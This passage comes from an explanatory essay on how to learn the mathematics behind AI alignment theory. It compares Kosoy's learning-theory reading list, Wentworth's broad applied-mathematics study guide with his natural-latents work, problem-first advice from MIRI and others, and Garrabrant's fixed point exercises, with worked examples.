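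A rough calculation explains the size of this figure. If the gambler divides the rounds equally, each machine gets 1,000 pulls, which is enough to estimate its average to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. When the best machine leads by less than this, the gambler cannot reliably identify it and may lose up to 0.03 a round by choosing another. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss comes to about 316. If the best machine leads by much more, the gambler can find it sooner and lose less. With a million rounds, the loss per round falls to about 0.003.

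A gambler with low regret can still do badly, because regret compares the gambler only with someone who always plays the best machine, and all ten may pay badly. The bound also limits only the total loss, not the loss in any particular round. The gambler has to try bad machines to find out that they are bad, which is harmless here because a bad pull loses at most 1 and doesn't change the machines. Alignment researchers worry most about actions that nobody can undo, which a bandit problem doesn't include.

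### From bandits to partly specified environments

In a Markov decision process, an agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, so a choice now can affect which choices are available later. Kosoy's readers learn about these models from a chapter of Russell and Norvig and from the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*. They then move on to reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn from rewards, using an unfinished textbook by Agarwal and colleagues, recorded lectures and six papers.

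The first paper in this part, by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer, shows how much harder learning becomes. It gives an algorithm with regret of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D is the diameter, the average time the quickest policy takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 5, the formula gives about 31,600 after 10,000 steps, which is useless because the agent could not have lost more than 10,000. The average regret per step falls to 0.03 only after 100 million steps, while the gambler reached that figure in 10,000 rounds.

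Real environments have far more than 20 states. A model with 100 objects, each in one of 10 conditions, has 10^100 states. Any practical learner must therefore exploit structure in its environment, such as parts that do not affect one another or processes that run at different speeds. Several papers on the list relax the basic model. In one, by Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour, the agent sees only part of the state. In another, by Ortner and colleagues, it also has to learn how to represent the state. Kosoy told Petillo that learning such representations is a "big piece missing from the theory".

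Traps cause a more basic difficulty. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 every round for ever, and behind the other it receives nothing. If the agent doesn't know which door is which and tosses a coin, it loses half a point a round on average, however long it lives. No strategy can do better in both possible worlds, and the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot return. Regret bounds therefore usually exclude traps, although the real world has many. Kosoy discusses one way round the problem, in which the agent starts with actions it knows to be safe and uses them to discover others. The guarantee then compares the agent only with policies it could have discovered safely.

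Even without traps, simple environments can be slow to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that regret in a bandit setting scales with the square root of the amount of information to learn. Kosoy uses a password game to explain why a similar bound fails for more general environments. The agent types 20 binary digits, earns a reward if they match the password, and otherwise has to start again. The game takes few bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password needs only 20 keystrokes. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so an agent that has to learn the password needs about half a million attempts on average.

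All these results assume that the true environment is one of those the agent considers (realizability). A real agent is smaller than its world and cannot simulate all of it, especially when the world contains other agents trying to predict what the agent will do. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied an agent playing repeatedly against an opponent whose actions it cannot see. They showed that it is statistically hard for the agent to do nearly as well as the best response in hindsight. They therefore used a weaker standard, the value the agent could secure against the worst possible opponent, and found an algorithm whose regret after K episodes is of order K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 episodes, K^(2/3) is about 464, while √K is 100.

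The reading leads up to infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent that cannot fully describe its environment works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Kosoy discusses it in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Her own papers have followed much the same path. She published one on linear bandits in May 2024 and another in April 2025 that adapts the decision-estimation theory in the last of the six papers on reinforcement learning.

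### Agent foundations, the agenda and the bonus material

The agent foundations part begins with two works by MIRI researchers, *Functional Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky and Soares and *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant. Decision theorists in this tradition often discuss Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. A reliable predictor has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box. Whatever the second box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, but people who take one box leave with far more money.

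Kosoy treats this puzzle as a case where realizability fails. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot also simulate the predictor without circularity. She says that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in such problems. If she is right, a student who wants to understand these problems needs learning theory as well as the older decision theory.

The material on the agenda itself covers infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning and what Kosoy calls formal computational realism. A recorded talk covers metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the outputs as they learn from the outside world. These agents are her approach to logical uncertainty, which Soares's readers studied through probabilities for the sentences of a formal language.

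*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, is MIRI's best-known work on the same problem. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Kosoy thinks it may prove useful, but she objects that its guarantees hold only in the long run and give no useful rate of learning. They also concern the accuracy of the algorithm's beliefs, while she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. These objections probably explain why she put the paper in the bonus material.

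The other bonus entries are *Cartesian Frames*, two of Kosoy's own earlier papers, and Sumio Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Watanabe's book is the basis of singular learning theory, one of the approaches researchers are using to explain deep learning. Kosoy told Petillo that people in that field work much more closely with experimenters than she or MIRI did.

Kosoy admitted that she had not read every entry on the list in full, and she was puzzled when LessWrong users considered it for their annual review of the best posts, because she saw it as "just a self-study list". She does use it to teach her scholars in the MATS programme, so it gets more of a test than a private reading list would.

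In 2021, Kosoy gave a much shorter list for her own programme in the same discussion where Garrabrant explained the thinking behind MIRI's guide. She recommended four works: Goldreich on complexity, Durrett on probability, *Understanding Machine Learning*, and a survey of bandit problems by Sébastien Bubeck and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi. She was not yet sure what to recommend on functional analysis, algorithmic information theory or Markov decision processes. All four works are still on her list, though the survey is now an alternative or complement to *Bandit Algorithms*. A reader who wants to try the subject before committing to the whole list could reasonably start with these four.

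### Lectures and mentoring

Several sets of lectures can help with the reading, including the video lectures Kosoy recorded with her MATS scholars of Winter 2024. Her lectures leave out metacognitive agents and infra-Bayesian physicalism (her theory of agents as computations that the universe runs). She apologised for the sound quality.

A second series, *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* (Kosoy, 2025), is for people who need to catch up on the mathematics before working on the agenda. It contains recordings of a course that Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised, with lecture notes, homework and recorded discussions of the homework. The recordings probably come from the six-week course that Gergely and Kōshin advertised, at four hours a week. That course covered Markov decision processes, bandits and sample-size results, including those for infinite hypothesis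 classes. The organisers have no plans to run it again, so new students have no teacher to mark their homework.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* helps readers move from standard theory to Kosoy's own. Gelb explains the motivation, summarises reinforcement learning theory, including regret and traps, and then extends the same ideas to sets of probability distributions. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend it to newcomers in place of their own posts, which use obsolete notation.

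Kosoy expects much more from people she mentors. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her through the PIBBSS summer fellowship. Her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science, though she does not insist on formal credentials. She requires a strong background in mathematics and experience of mathematical research, including proofs of original, non-trivial theorems. She also prefers applicants with an academic publication or something comparable. In most projects, a fellow takes an existing idea from the agenda and explains it more rigorously than anyone has so far, perhaps proving some basic results.

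Kosoy (2025) had set the same requirements a year earlier for a programme of her own, in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. Applicants would also have taken a mathematics test, and she expected to accept two to four of them. Early interest was modest, and she later cancelled the programme for lack of funding. Both calls required experience of proving new theorems and gave only "bonus points" for knowing the fields on the reading list. Someone who had worked through the whole list alone would still need that experience before applying.

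## Wentworth's case for broad applied mathematics

Kosoy asks students to learn one area of mathematics well enough to prove new theorems in it. In his *Study Guide*, Wentworth instead recommends some acquaintance with about forty subjects, including differential equations, game theory and synthetic biology. He gives four principles for choosing what to study and how much:

1. Prefer breadth to depth. A first exposure to a subject teaches students which questions to ask and which tools exist, and they can look up the details later. Further study adds less and less.
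2. Practise applying ideas outside the field they came from. Most courses neglect this, though applied mathematics and basic physics are partial exceptions.
3. Be able to model anything. Students who cannot see how to model some system, even in principle, should study a field that has good tools for it.
4. Study a lot. Wentworth traced his main ideas about alignment to many different subjects, and he expected most alignment researchers to recommend less study than he did.

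Following the last principle, he often worked through a textbook or recorded lectures before taking the course at his own college, and he sat in on half a dozen courses at places where he had no affiliation.

### Problems that existing tools do not solve

Wentworth had already argued for this kind of study in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*. People who build bridges or treat infections mostly need to carry out known methods reliably. We don't know how to build fusion power plants or prevent cancer, and Wentworth puts neural networks in the same group. If existing specialists' methods were good enough for such a problem, it would no longer be a research problem. Anyone who hopes to do better than the specialists therefore has to bring in ideas from elsewhere, without knowing beforehand which ones will help.

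This argument shows that a field's own tools fall short, but not that another field has the missing ones. Helm's colleague at MIRI expected alignment to require new mathematics. A reader commenting on *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand* raised a similar worry. The pioneers of computer science had to ask what a computation was, and skill at spotting where a known technique applies seems less useful for a question like that. The reply was that working on a wide variety of problems should also teach people to formulate new ones. Alan Turing's work partly supports both sides. He adapted his diagonal argument from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, but first he had to define a computing machine.

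Breadth helps only if students notice when a tool applies. Wentworth therefore suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new technique on one of them. His own list included fusion power, ageing, factoring large integers, beating the financial markets and genetically engineering a dragon. He chose most of his college classes because they seemed relevant to at least one of these. When he first studied linear algebra, he used it to look for investments with uncorrelated returns and spent a long time trying to factor integers with it. He also applied theorems about consistent preferences to financial markets, which he says led directly to his later piece on agents made of subagents.

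Wentworth illustrates the benefit with a card game, Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player has to find a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. Suppose three cards show red and blue, blue and green, and red and green. Together they have two dots of each colour, so they are a solution.

With 60 cards, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 36 years to try them all. But we can write each card as a column of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each colour it shows. The three cards above become (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). In an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these columns add up to (0,0,0). Solving the game therefore means solving a system of linear equations, which students learn to do by row reduction in a first linear algebra course. For 60 cards and 60 colours, row reduction takes roughly 60³ = 216,000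 steps, which a computer can do in well under a second.

For someone who knows linear algebra, the hard part is noticing that the game is a linear algebra problem. Wentworth also uses the example to argue that abstract algebra is rarely worth a course. Students usually learn to do row reduction with this unusual arithmetic in abstract algebra, but anyone who understands ordinary row reduction can work out that the method still applies. The example isn't conclusive, because a student who had taken the course might have recognised the structure sooner.

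Ordinary coursework gives students practice in doing row reduction but little practice in recognising when to use it. Wentworth suggested other exercises, such as reading a problem in lay terms and deciding which keywords to search for, or finding an application for a theorem that is unlike any they have seen. He admitted that he had never used such exercises much himself. He designed them to imitate what he had ended up doing while working on his hard problems.

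### The three groups of subjects

Wentworth divides the subjects into technical foundations, an imagined "major" in agency and alignment, and extras that are useful for modelling other systems.

| Group | Main subjects | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical foundations | Programming, data structures, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, multivariate calculus, convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, microeconomics, proofs | What a strong science and engineering college might require of everyone |
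| Agency and alignment "major" | Introductory AI, causality, information theory, machine learning, algorithms, numerical methods, biology, economics, game theory, control theory, dynamical systems, statistical mechanics | Models of agents, and examples of them |
| Useful in general | Theoretical mechanics, quantum mechanics, electromagnetism, electronics, robotics, continuum mechanics, mathematical finance, Fourier methods, partial differential equations | Work on other problems that nobody yet understands |

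Wentworth gives physics and engineering a much larger place than Soares's guide or Kosoy's list does. He credits a course in differential equations with taking him from knowing how to model a few scattered things to knowing how to model all but a few. He also argues that convex optimisation, the study of problems in which any local optimum is the best solution overall, will one day be a standard course. Linear algebra became one in American colleges only in the 1950s and 1960s.

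Biology is in the "major" because evolution has produced many systems that behave like agents. When a student asked in the comments how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency, one reply suggested starting with the bacterium *E. coli*. The exercise is to work out how to calculate the bacterium's model of the world and its preferences from the cell's chemistry alone. Nobody has a good answer, so students mainly learn which concepts are missing.

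Wentworth does not think students need to cover everything. In his view, each subject gives them more ideas to draw on, and he does not expect all the material to suddenly make sense at some point.

### The mathematics behind natural abstraction

Causality, information theory, chaos and statistical mechanics bear most directly on Wentworth's own research.

**Causality** contributes the idea of a variable that accounts for the connection between other variables. Suppose we flip a bent coin 2,000 times and split the results into two batches of 1,000. If we don't know the coin's bias, the first batch helps us predict the second. The bias mediates between the two batches because, once we know it, the first batch no longer helps us predict the second.

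**Information theory** lets researchers state such conditions exactly and measure how closely they hold. In the coin example, either batch alone lets us estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The information about the bias is redundant because we could lose either batch and still have most of it.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell use these two conditions, mediation and redundancy, to define a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model includes although nobody observes it directly, such as the coin's bias. A short argument shows why two agents should agree on a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents, A and B. In the ideal case, where both latents meet the conditions perfectly:

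1. B is redundant, so we can work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree.
2. A mediates, so once we know A, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The two answers are then independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So once we know A, there is only one possible value for B.
4. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that B determines A.

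Alice's latent and Bob's therefore carry the same information, even if they describe it differently. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, since 1,000 flips give only an estimate of the bias. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the result to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If some activity inside a network meets both conditions for the rolls of a die, it must approximately match what a person means by the die's bias.

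**Chaos** helps explain why most details of a system stop mattering at a distance. Suppose a gas behaves like colliding billiard balls, and each collision multiplies any error in our knowledge of a ball's path by 10. A measurement accurate to 15 decimal places is useless after about 15 collisions, and each extra decimal place extends our predictions by only one collision. The total energy stays predictable because collisions conserve it. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* points out that even a superintelligence could realistically do no better than track quantities like energy, so it would describe the gas much as a human physicist does.

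**Statistical mechanics** shows how to make predictions from the few quantities that remain. Physicists spread probability as evenly as the known energy allows, and can then derive laws such as PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Wentworth said that skipping statistical mechanics was probably his biggest mistake in choosing undergraduate courses.

Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* extends the idea from gases to everyday objects. An abstraction of something is a summary of the information about it that is relevant far away. In one example from his slides, the strengths of successive patterns of correlation fall from 598,000 to 121 to 0.19. Almost all the correlation is in the first pattern, so a single number would summarise most of it. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked whether this amounted to replacing the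 distinction between microscopic and macroscopic in Jaynes's physics with one between near and far, and was told that it did.

Physical chaos cannot account for every human concept. For example, whether an old document is accurate may make no predictable difference to the future, yet people use the concept of accuracy easily. A student extending the theory to such cases would need another notion of distance.

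### The N Economists problem

Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely include something like a market. For students who want to learn market models the hard way, he suggests working out who ends up with what when N economists meet, each with some goods and a utility function. He allows some standard assumptions, namely that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, that each good has a single price, and that people always want more of a good but value each extra unit less.

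Suppose person A owns one unit of good 1 and person B owns one unit of good 2. Whatever the prices, A spends 60% of their wealth on good 1, B spends 30% of theirs on it, and both spend the rest on good 2. They spend this way if A's utility is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y and B's is 0.3 ln x + 0.7 ln y, where x and y are the amounts of goods 1 and 2 that each person has. Only relative prices matter, so we can set the price of good 2 to 1 and call the price of good 1 p.

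1. A's wealth is p. A spends 0.6p on good 1 and gets 0.6 units, whatever the price.
2. B's wealth is 1. B spends 0.3 on good 1 and gets 0.3/p units.
3. There is only one unit of good 1, so 0.6 + 0.3/p = 1, which gives p = 0.75.
4. A has 0.3 left to spend on good 2 and ends with (0.6, 0.3). B ends with (0.4, 0.7).

At this point, both would exchange a little of good 1 for good 2 at a rate of 0.75, so no further trade could benefit one without harming the other. The same division also maximises the sum of B's utility and 0.75 times A's utility. Solving that optimisation problem gives the prices, 0.75 and 1, which measure how much an extra unit of each good would add to the sum. This is probably why Wentworth tells students to learn convex optimisation first.

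The exercise trains students to turn a verbal description into equations, and to see how a price can coordinate people who want different things. With many people and less convenient utility functions, wealth depends on prices and prices depend on what everyone buys, so students have to solve for wealth, prices and purchases together.

Wentworth recommends more elaborate market models, in which people also plan for an uncertain future, mainly to those who want to work on other poorly understood problems. A commenter warned that several leading economists, including Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, doubt the value of these models. Wentworth agreed that economists mostly use primitive versions with very restrictive utility functions, and gave as an example the family that includes the logarithmic functions above. However, he was less interested in forecasting whole economies than in modelling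 collections of agents, and he thought a single person might be such a collection.

### What readers thought was missing

One commenter called stochastic processes, the mathematics of random change over time, the biggest omission from the *Study Guide*. The commenter also wanted measure theory, analysis, abstract algebra, topology, cryptography and a serious course in logic that included Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

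Wentworth accepted cryptography but replied that analysis, algebra and topology were the kind of prerequisites he would skip, because the introductory classes spend a lot of time on dull material and later classes usually review the useful parts. He had learned the measure theory he needed, and a good deal about stochastic processes, from mathematical finance. He thought students should know the core concepts of logic, but that proving everything carefully was "extremely tedious".

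His own research partly supports him. The argument that two natural latents must match relies only on elementary facts about independence. The critic also has a point, since one of the cases in *Natural Latents* is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose such a chain has two groups of states, moves quickly within each group, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing groups at each step. After 100 steps, its exact starting state hardly matters, but there is still a 91% chance that the chain is in the group where it started. A student has to know about Markov chains to think of this model but needs little more than linear algebra to analyse it, as Wentworth had said of Markov chains in general.

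Measure theory is harder to avoid in proofs about continuous quantities or processes that run forever. Someone who skips it could follow much of Wentworth's work but would struggle with Kosoy's. Similarly, knowing the core concepts of logic is enough to understand what Löb's theorem implies, but not to design a program like PrudentBot, which relies on two proof systems.

A second commenter had found abstract algebra very useful, particularly for understanding symmetry as what stays the same under certain operations. This commenter agreed that the usual introduction to measure theory was not worth including, and wished for a book that collected the few useful concepts from each field.

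Another reader asked about learning theory, and someone replied that, as far as they knew, the field had never produced a practically useful result. Kosoy agrees that the theory does not yet explain deep learning, but its practical record matters less to her because she wants to use it to get guarantees about future systems.

One reader objected to breadth itself and advised studying one to three small topics in extreme depth, because some connections aren't visible to someone who knows only the basics. The reader's example was the theory of formal grammars, which classifies languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Someone who knows it well can look at a file format and estimate how much control a malicious file could gain over the program that reads it. Wentworth's own history fits this advice better than it fits his first principle. He felt he had learned linear algebra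 well only after reading three textbooks on it and taking two courses in it and two more in linear systems.

### How far the advice depends on Wentworth's college

Wentworth studied at Harvey Mudd College, a very selective college that teaches only science, engineering and mathematics. When he described analysis and algebra as introductory, the critic pointed out that they are among the hardest undergraduate courses at most universities. Wentworth conceded that his college was probably unusual, since its mathematics students took both subjects in their second or third year. He suggested that students at a typical university go straight to graduate courses instead.

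This advice is risky for anyone who has not yet learned to write proofs. Wentworth considers proofs essential for alignment theory and acknowledges that colleges often teach them in the first analysis course. He recommends learning them elsewhere if possible, but many students will not have a good alternative. Those students should probably take analysis, or another proof-heavy course, before trying graduate mathematics.

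The material also takes a long time to learn. Wentworth took five or six years to learn most of it, starting in high school, and he covered far more in college than most people he knew. He doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without much better teaching material. When a reader suggested that people might go twice as fast outside college, he found this plausible for some but did not expect it to work for most. Another commenter thought the list was too long, and advised students to find an established researcher who could tell them what to learn next.

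### The linear algebra lectures

Wentworth later recorded six weekly talks, the *Applied Linear Algebra Lecture Series*, on topics he needs in his work but that courses tend to omit or mention only briefly. He warned viewers that he had prepared very little and that the lectures contain errors and too few examples. But they cover only what he remembered without looking it up, which he took as a sign that the material was useful.

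The first lecture is about common uses of linear algebra, such as approximating a system near a steady state to check whether small disturbances die away. The second is about representing large matrices efficiently. In the third, Wentworth discusses the patterns people are likely to see when they plot a matrix as an image, and how to exploit them. For example, a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but if five underlying patterns generate the whole table, 100,000 numbers are enough to describe it. Searching for summaries of information at a distance leads to this kind of structure.

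The fourth lecture includes a warning about eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. If two of them have almost the same stretching factor, a tiny change to the matrix can turn them a long way. For example, if we start with the 2 × 2 matrix that has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, adding 0.001 to the top left entry gives eigenvectors along the axes, but adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries instead gives eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes. A researcher who treated such directions as meaningful features of the data could easily be interpreting noise. The last two lectures cover symmetry, including Fourier transforms, and changes of coordinates in integrals.

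One commenter, who had only skimmed the first lecture, found the writing on the whiteboard almost unreadable. The series would also be difficult as a first course. Stanford has a more systematic advanced course in applied linear algebra, which treats estimation, control and approximation as questions about one equation, y = Ax. A student could take a course like that first, then use Wentworth's lectures to see which parts he relies on.

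### Newer courses on natural abstraction

Few people could write a curriculum for natural abstraction. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff work on it. The closest thing to a course by other researchers is a one-day module on natural latents and a related theory, condensation, in Iliad's 2026 materials. The previous day of the syllabus covers computational mechanics, which studies the internal structure that any near-optimal predictor of a random process should have. Students look at evidence that neural networks trained on such processes develop this structure.

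The prerequisites for the whole Iliad course are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. They don't include analysis, measure theory, or most of the physics, biology and economics that Wentworth recommends. This suggests that a student can learn the existing theory of natural latents with much less preparation than he advises. His case for the rest depends on whether people who want to extend the theory will need ideas from those fields. According to *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, the course was due to run again in August, September and November 2026, with an emphasis on broad coverage of alignment.

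Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also concerns when different agents will use the same concepts. Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, begins with Claude Shannon's theory of how to encode information, so a student who has followed Wentworth's advice on information theory is well prepared for it. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* gives the first mathematical comparison of the two theories.

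For a gentler start, students can read *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, which also covers the subject's relevance to alignment. The 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth's account of his research programme, describes natural latents as a major foothold but adds that the main focus of the work has since moved elsewhere.

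## The case for learning mathematics as problems require it

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), posted thirteen days after his *Study Guide*, Wentworth advised people with a broad technical background to try the problem and see how they got on. He explained that nobody yet knows which combination of subjects alignment theory requires, and that trying the problem gives people direct evidence of which tools would help. He still referred high-school students and undergraduates to the *Study Guide*. He thought an independent researcher probably needed a graduate-level education, with or without the degree.

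Other researchers give similar advice to people who know much less mathematics. They want newcomers to start on a research problem early and learn most of their mathematics when the problem calls for it.

### Starting with questions

MIRI has moved towards this view. In notices it placed above Soares's guide in 2019 and 2022, it recommended starting with its *Alignment Research Field Guide*. In the 2019 notice, it suggested returning to the textbooks and papers afterwards to learn more about the topics the reader wanted to pursue. MIRI wrote the field guide mainly for MIRIx groups, which are outside groups that work on open problems.

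People sometimes asked the team how anyone could do real research in an afternoon, when even a summer internship seems too short. The team thought this worry came from a mistaken picture of research, in which people first study what others have worked out and then try to add to it. There is always more to study, and it is hard to predict how much anyone needs to know before doing original work, so people who accept this picture can hesitate indefinitely. They may also read paper after paper on the unspoken assumption that somebody else knows exactly what they need to learn.

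MIRI suggests a different procedure, which a person can follow alone or in a group:

1. Write a list of questions about things you find confusing or don't know how to do. If you have no questions, assume that you can solve the whole problem and describe the solution until you get stuck.
2. Choose the question that interests you most.
3. Write down anything that might be relevant, without worrying yet about whether it is true. Then rework each claim until it is definitely true or false.
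4. Look for the simplest case that still confuses you, and work through it.

The need for mathematics usually arises in the third step. Suppose a student asks how a machine could trust a successor that reasons as it does. The student might begin with the claim that the machine can believe anything its successor proves. The student could make this precise by writing it as □P → P and asking whether the machine can prove it for every P. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system of proof. The student now has a reason to open a textbook on provability logic and knows what to look for in it.

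MIRI also considered the effect on the field as a whole, since newcomers who all absorb the same material first are likely to make the same assumptions. The team therefore told newcomers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" Soares, by contrast, had given his readers six problems that MIRI had already chosen.

In the discussion under his post on independent research, Wentworth recommended a similar exercise called the Alignment Game Tree. People propose a solution to alignment, look for a way it would fail, patch it and repeat. He expected that anyone who did this early, and then studied whatever seemed useful, would end up with different knowledge from other researchers. Another researcher in the discussion found it much easier to study a topic to do something with it than for its own sake. He had no research problem when he started, so he prepared a talk for beginners.

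### How long the lists take

In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), Akash and Thomas Larsen warned newcomers against trying to complete all of MIRI's course recommendations or Wentworth's guide. They said that this normally takes several years, whereas a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. The post recommends that newcomers learn four subjects very well (linear algebra, probability, basic machine learning, and multivariable differential calculus) and learn anything else as it comes up in their work.

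Soares had already warned against grinding through the material, and Akash described how the habit develops. People start learning machine learning, for example, without knowing which problem they hope to solve with it or how they will know when to stop. Akash also thought that reading first could keep people from having some ideas. Many find certain ideas easier to come up with before they know the literature, because other people's framings of a problem are hard to ignore afterwards.

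One commenter asked how people were supposed to reach the frontier so quickly. Another pointed out that many researchers who have made important contributions have doctorates, and that nobody seems close to solving alignment. Someone who can follow the existing research after a year may still know too little to go beyond it. On the other side, a commenter argued that two years of preparation would use up most of the time left if human-level AI is only two or three years away.

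The estimate also depends on the kind of research. Akash's four subjects may be enough for many experiments on neural networks, but following the proofs in Kosoy's agenda takes more.

In *Learning Math in Time for Alignment* (2024), Nicholas Kross wrote that five years was almost a reasonable time to learn a subfield or two well enough to contribute, but that AI capable of threatening human survival might be only a year or two away. Researchers can limit what they study if they can work backwards from the problem to the mathematics it needs. Kross was concerned about the case where they cannot, and where alignment may even require new mathematics, because people would then need a deep understanding of a lot of mathematics within a year or two. He therefore set out to find faster ways of learning and planned to test them on a reading list. He described his views as strong hunches, weakly held.

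### Asking a mentor

The commenter who found Wentworth's list too long claimed that guidance from a mentor "more-or-less obsoletes individual recommendations" of books and topics. The commenter thought that alignment had no clear boundaries as a subject, and that people could reach its central problems from linguistics, philosophy, biology or even the design of bots for video games. If so, no single list will suit everyone, but a mentor who knows what a student is working on can suggest what to read next.

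Alignment theory has few mentors, and Kosoy's cancelled programme would have had only a handful of places. A commenter on Wentworth's post acknowledged the shortage and suggested finding a good academic supervisor in a neighbouring field who would let a student work on safety. Most students will still depend on reading lists, which experts write for people they don't know.

### Garrabrant's exercises

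Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* is a compromise between a reading list and a research problem. When people asked him what mathematics to study for agent foundations, he had two answers: that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so, and that they should learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered these answers very similar because fixed point theorems come from all over mathematics.

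The *Fixed Points* sequence contains about 30 exercises in three sets, on topology, diagonalisation and iteration, followed by examples of research that uses the theorems. The exercises, which Garrabrant posted in November 2018, are not directly about AI safety and require little more than a first course in each subject. He expected students to look up unfamiliar terms, and suggested using the exercises as a goal while learning introductory mathematics from many fields.

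The simplest topological example is that every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. To prove it, let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(c) = 0 for some c in [0, 1], which means that f(c) = c. *The Brouwer fixed point theorem* (Palmieri, 2011) moves from this case to Brouwer's theorem, which extends it to discs, balls and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

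This matters for agents whose predictions affect what they predict. Suppose a radio station announces what share of drivers will use a bridge. If an announced share of p leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.6p, then an announcement of 50% comes true. The theorem guarantees that some announcement will come true whenever the actual share depends continuously on the announced share. If instead everyone avoids the bridge when the announced share is 50% or more and uses it otherwise, no announcement can come true.

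*Topological Fixed Point Exercises*, by Garrabrant and Eisenstat, begins with a puzzle about a path of vertices joined by edges, where each vertex is blue or green. If the leftmost vertex is blue and the rightmost is green, the colour changes an odd number of times, so an odd number of edges must join vertices of different colours. To find a fixed point of a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself, we can mark closely spaced points from 0 to 1 and colour each point x blue if f(x) > x and green otherwise. Unless 0 is a fixed point, it is blue, and 1 is always green. Some neighbouring pair must therefore differ in colour, and as we space the points more closely, such pairs close in on a fixed point. A version of the puzzle with triangles leads to Brouwer's theorem for the disc.

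Iteration can also find a fixed point. The function x/2 + 1 moves every number halfway towards 2, since (x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2. Starting from 10, we get 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and starting from 0, we get 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The distance from 2 halves at each step, so the sequence converges to 2 from any start. This function is a contraction, which means that it shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor. Continuity only guarantees that a fixed point exists, whereas a contraction of the number line has exactly one, which we can find by iterating.

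Reinforcement learning uses the same method. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 every round and values each round half as much as the one before. The total value V satisfies V = 1 + V/2, so V = 2. A program can find V by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with 1 plus half the guess.

In logic, the fixed point is a sentence. An exercise in *Exercises for Mathematical Logic* (2026) gives the exact statement of the diagonal lemma. For any formula φ(x), there is a sentence α such that a weak theory of arithmetic proves α ↔ φ(⌜α⌝), where ⌜α⌝ is the code number of α. The proof has three steps:

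1. Construct a formula ψ(x) that applies φ to the result of feeding a formula its own number. In symbols, the theory proves ψ(⌜χ⌝) ↔ φ(⌜χ(⌜χ⌝)⌝) for every formula χ(x).
2. Let χ be ψ itself. The theory then proves ψ(⌜ψ⌝) ↔ φ(⌜ψ(⌜ψ⌝)⌝).
3. Let α be the sentence ψ(⌜ψ⌝). Step 2 now reads α ↔ φ(⌜α⌝).

If φ(x) means "x is the number of a provable sentence", then α is equivalent to its own provability, like the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. If φ(x) means "x is not the number of a provable sentence", then α is Gödel's sentence, which a consistent system cannot prove.

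*Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* connects this kind of argument to sets and programs. Suppose a function f from a set T to itself has no fixed point. Then no list with one entry for each member of a set S can include every function from S to T. If there were such a list, with e_s the function listed under s, then the function h defined by h(s) = f(e_s(s)) would also be on it, say under a. Then h(a) = f(e_a(a)) = f(h(a)), so h(a) would be a fixed point of f, which has none.

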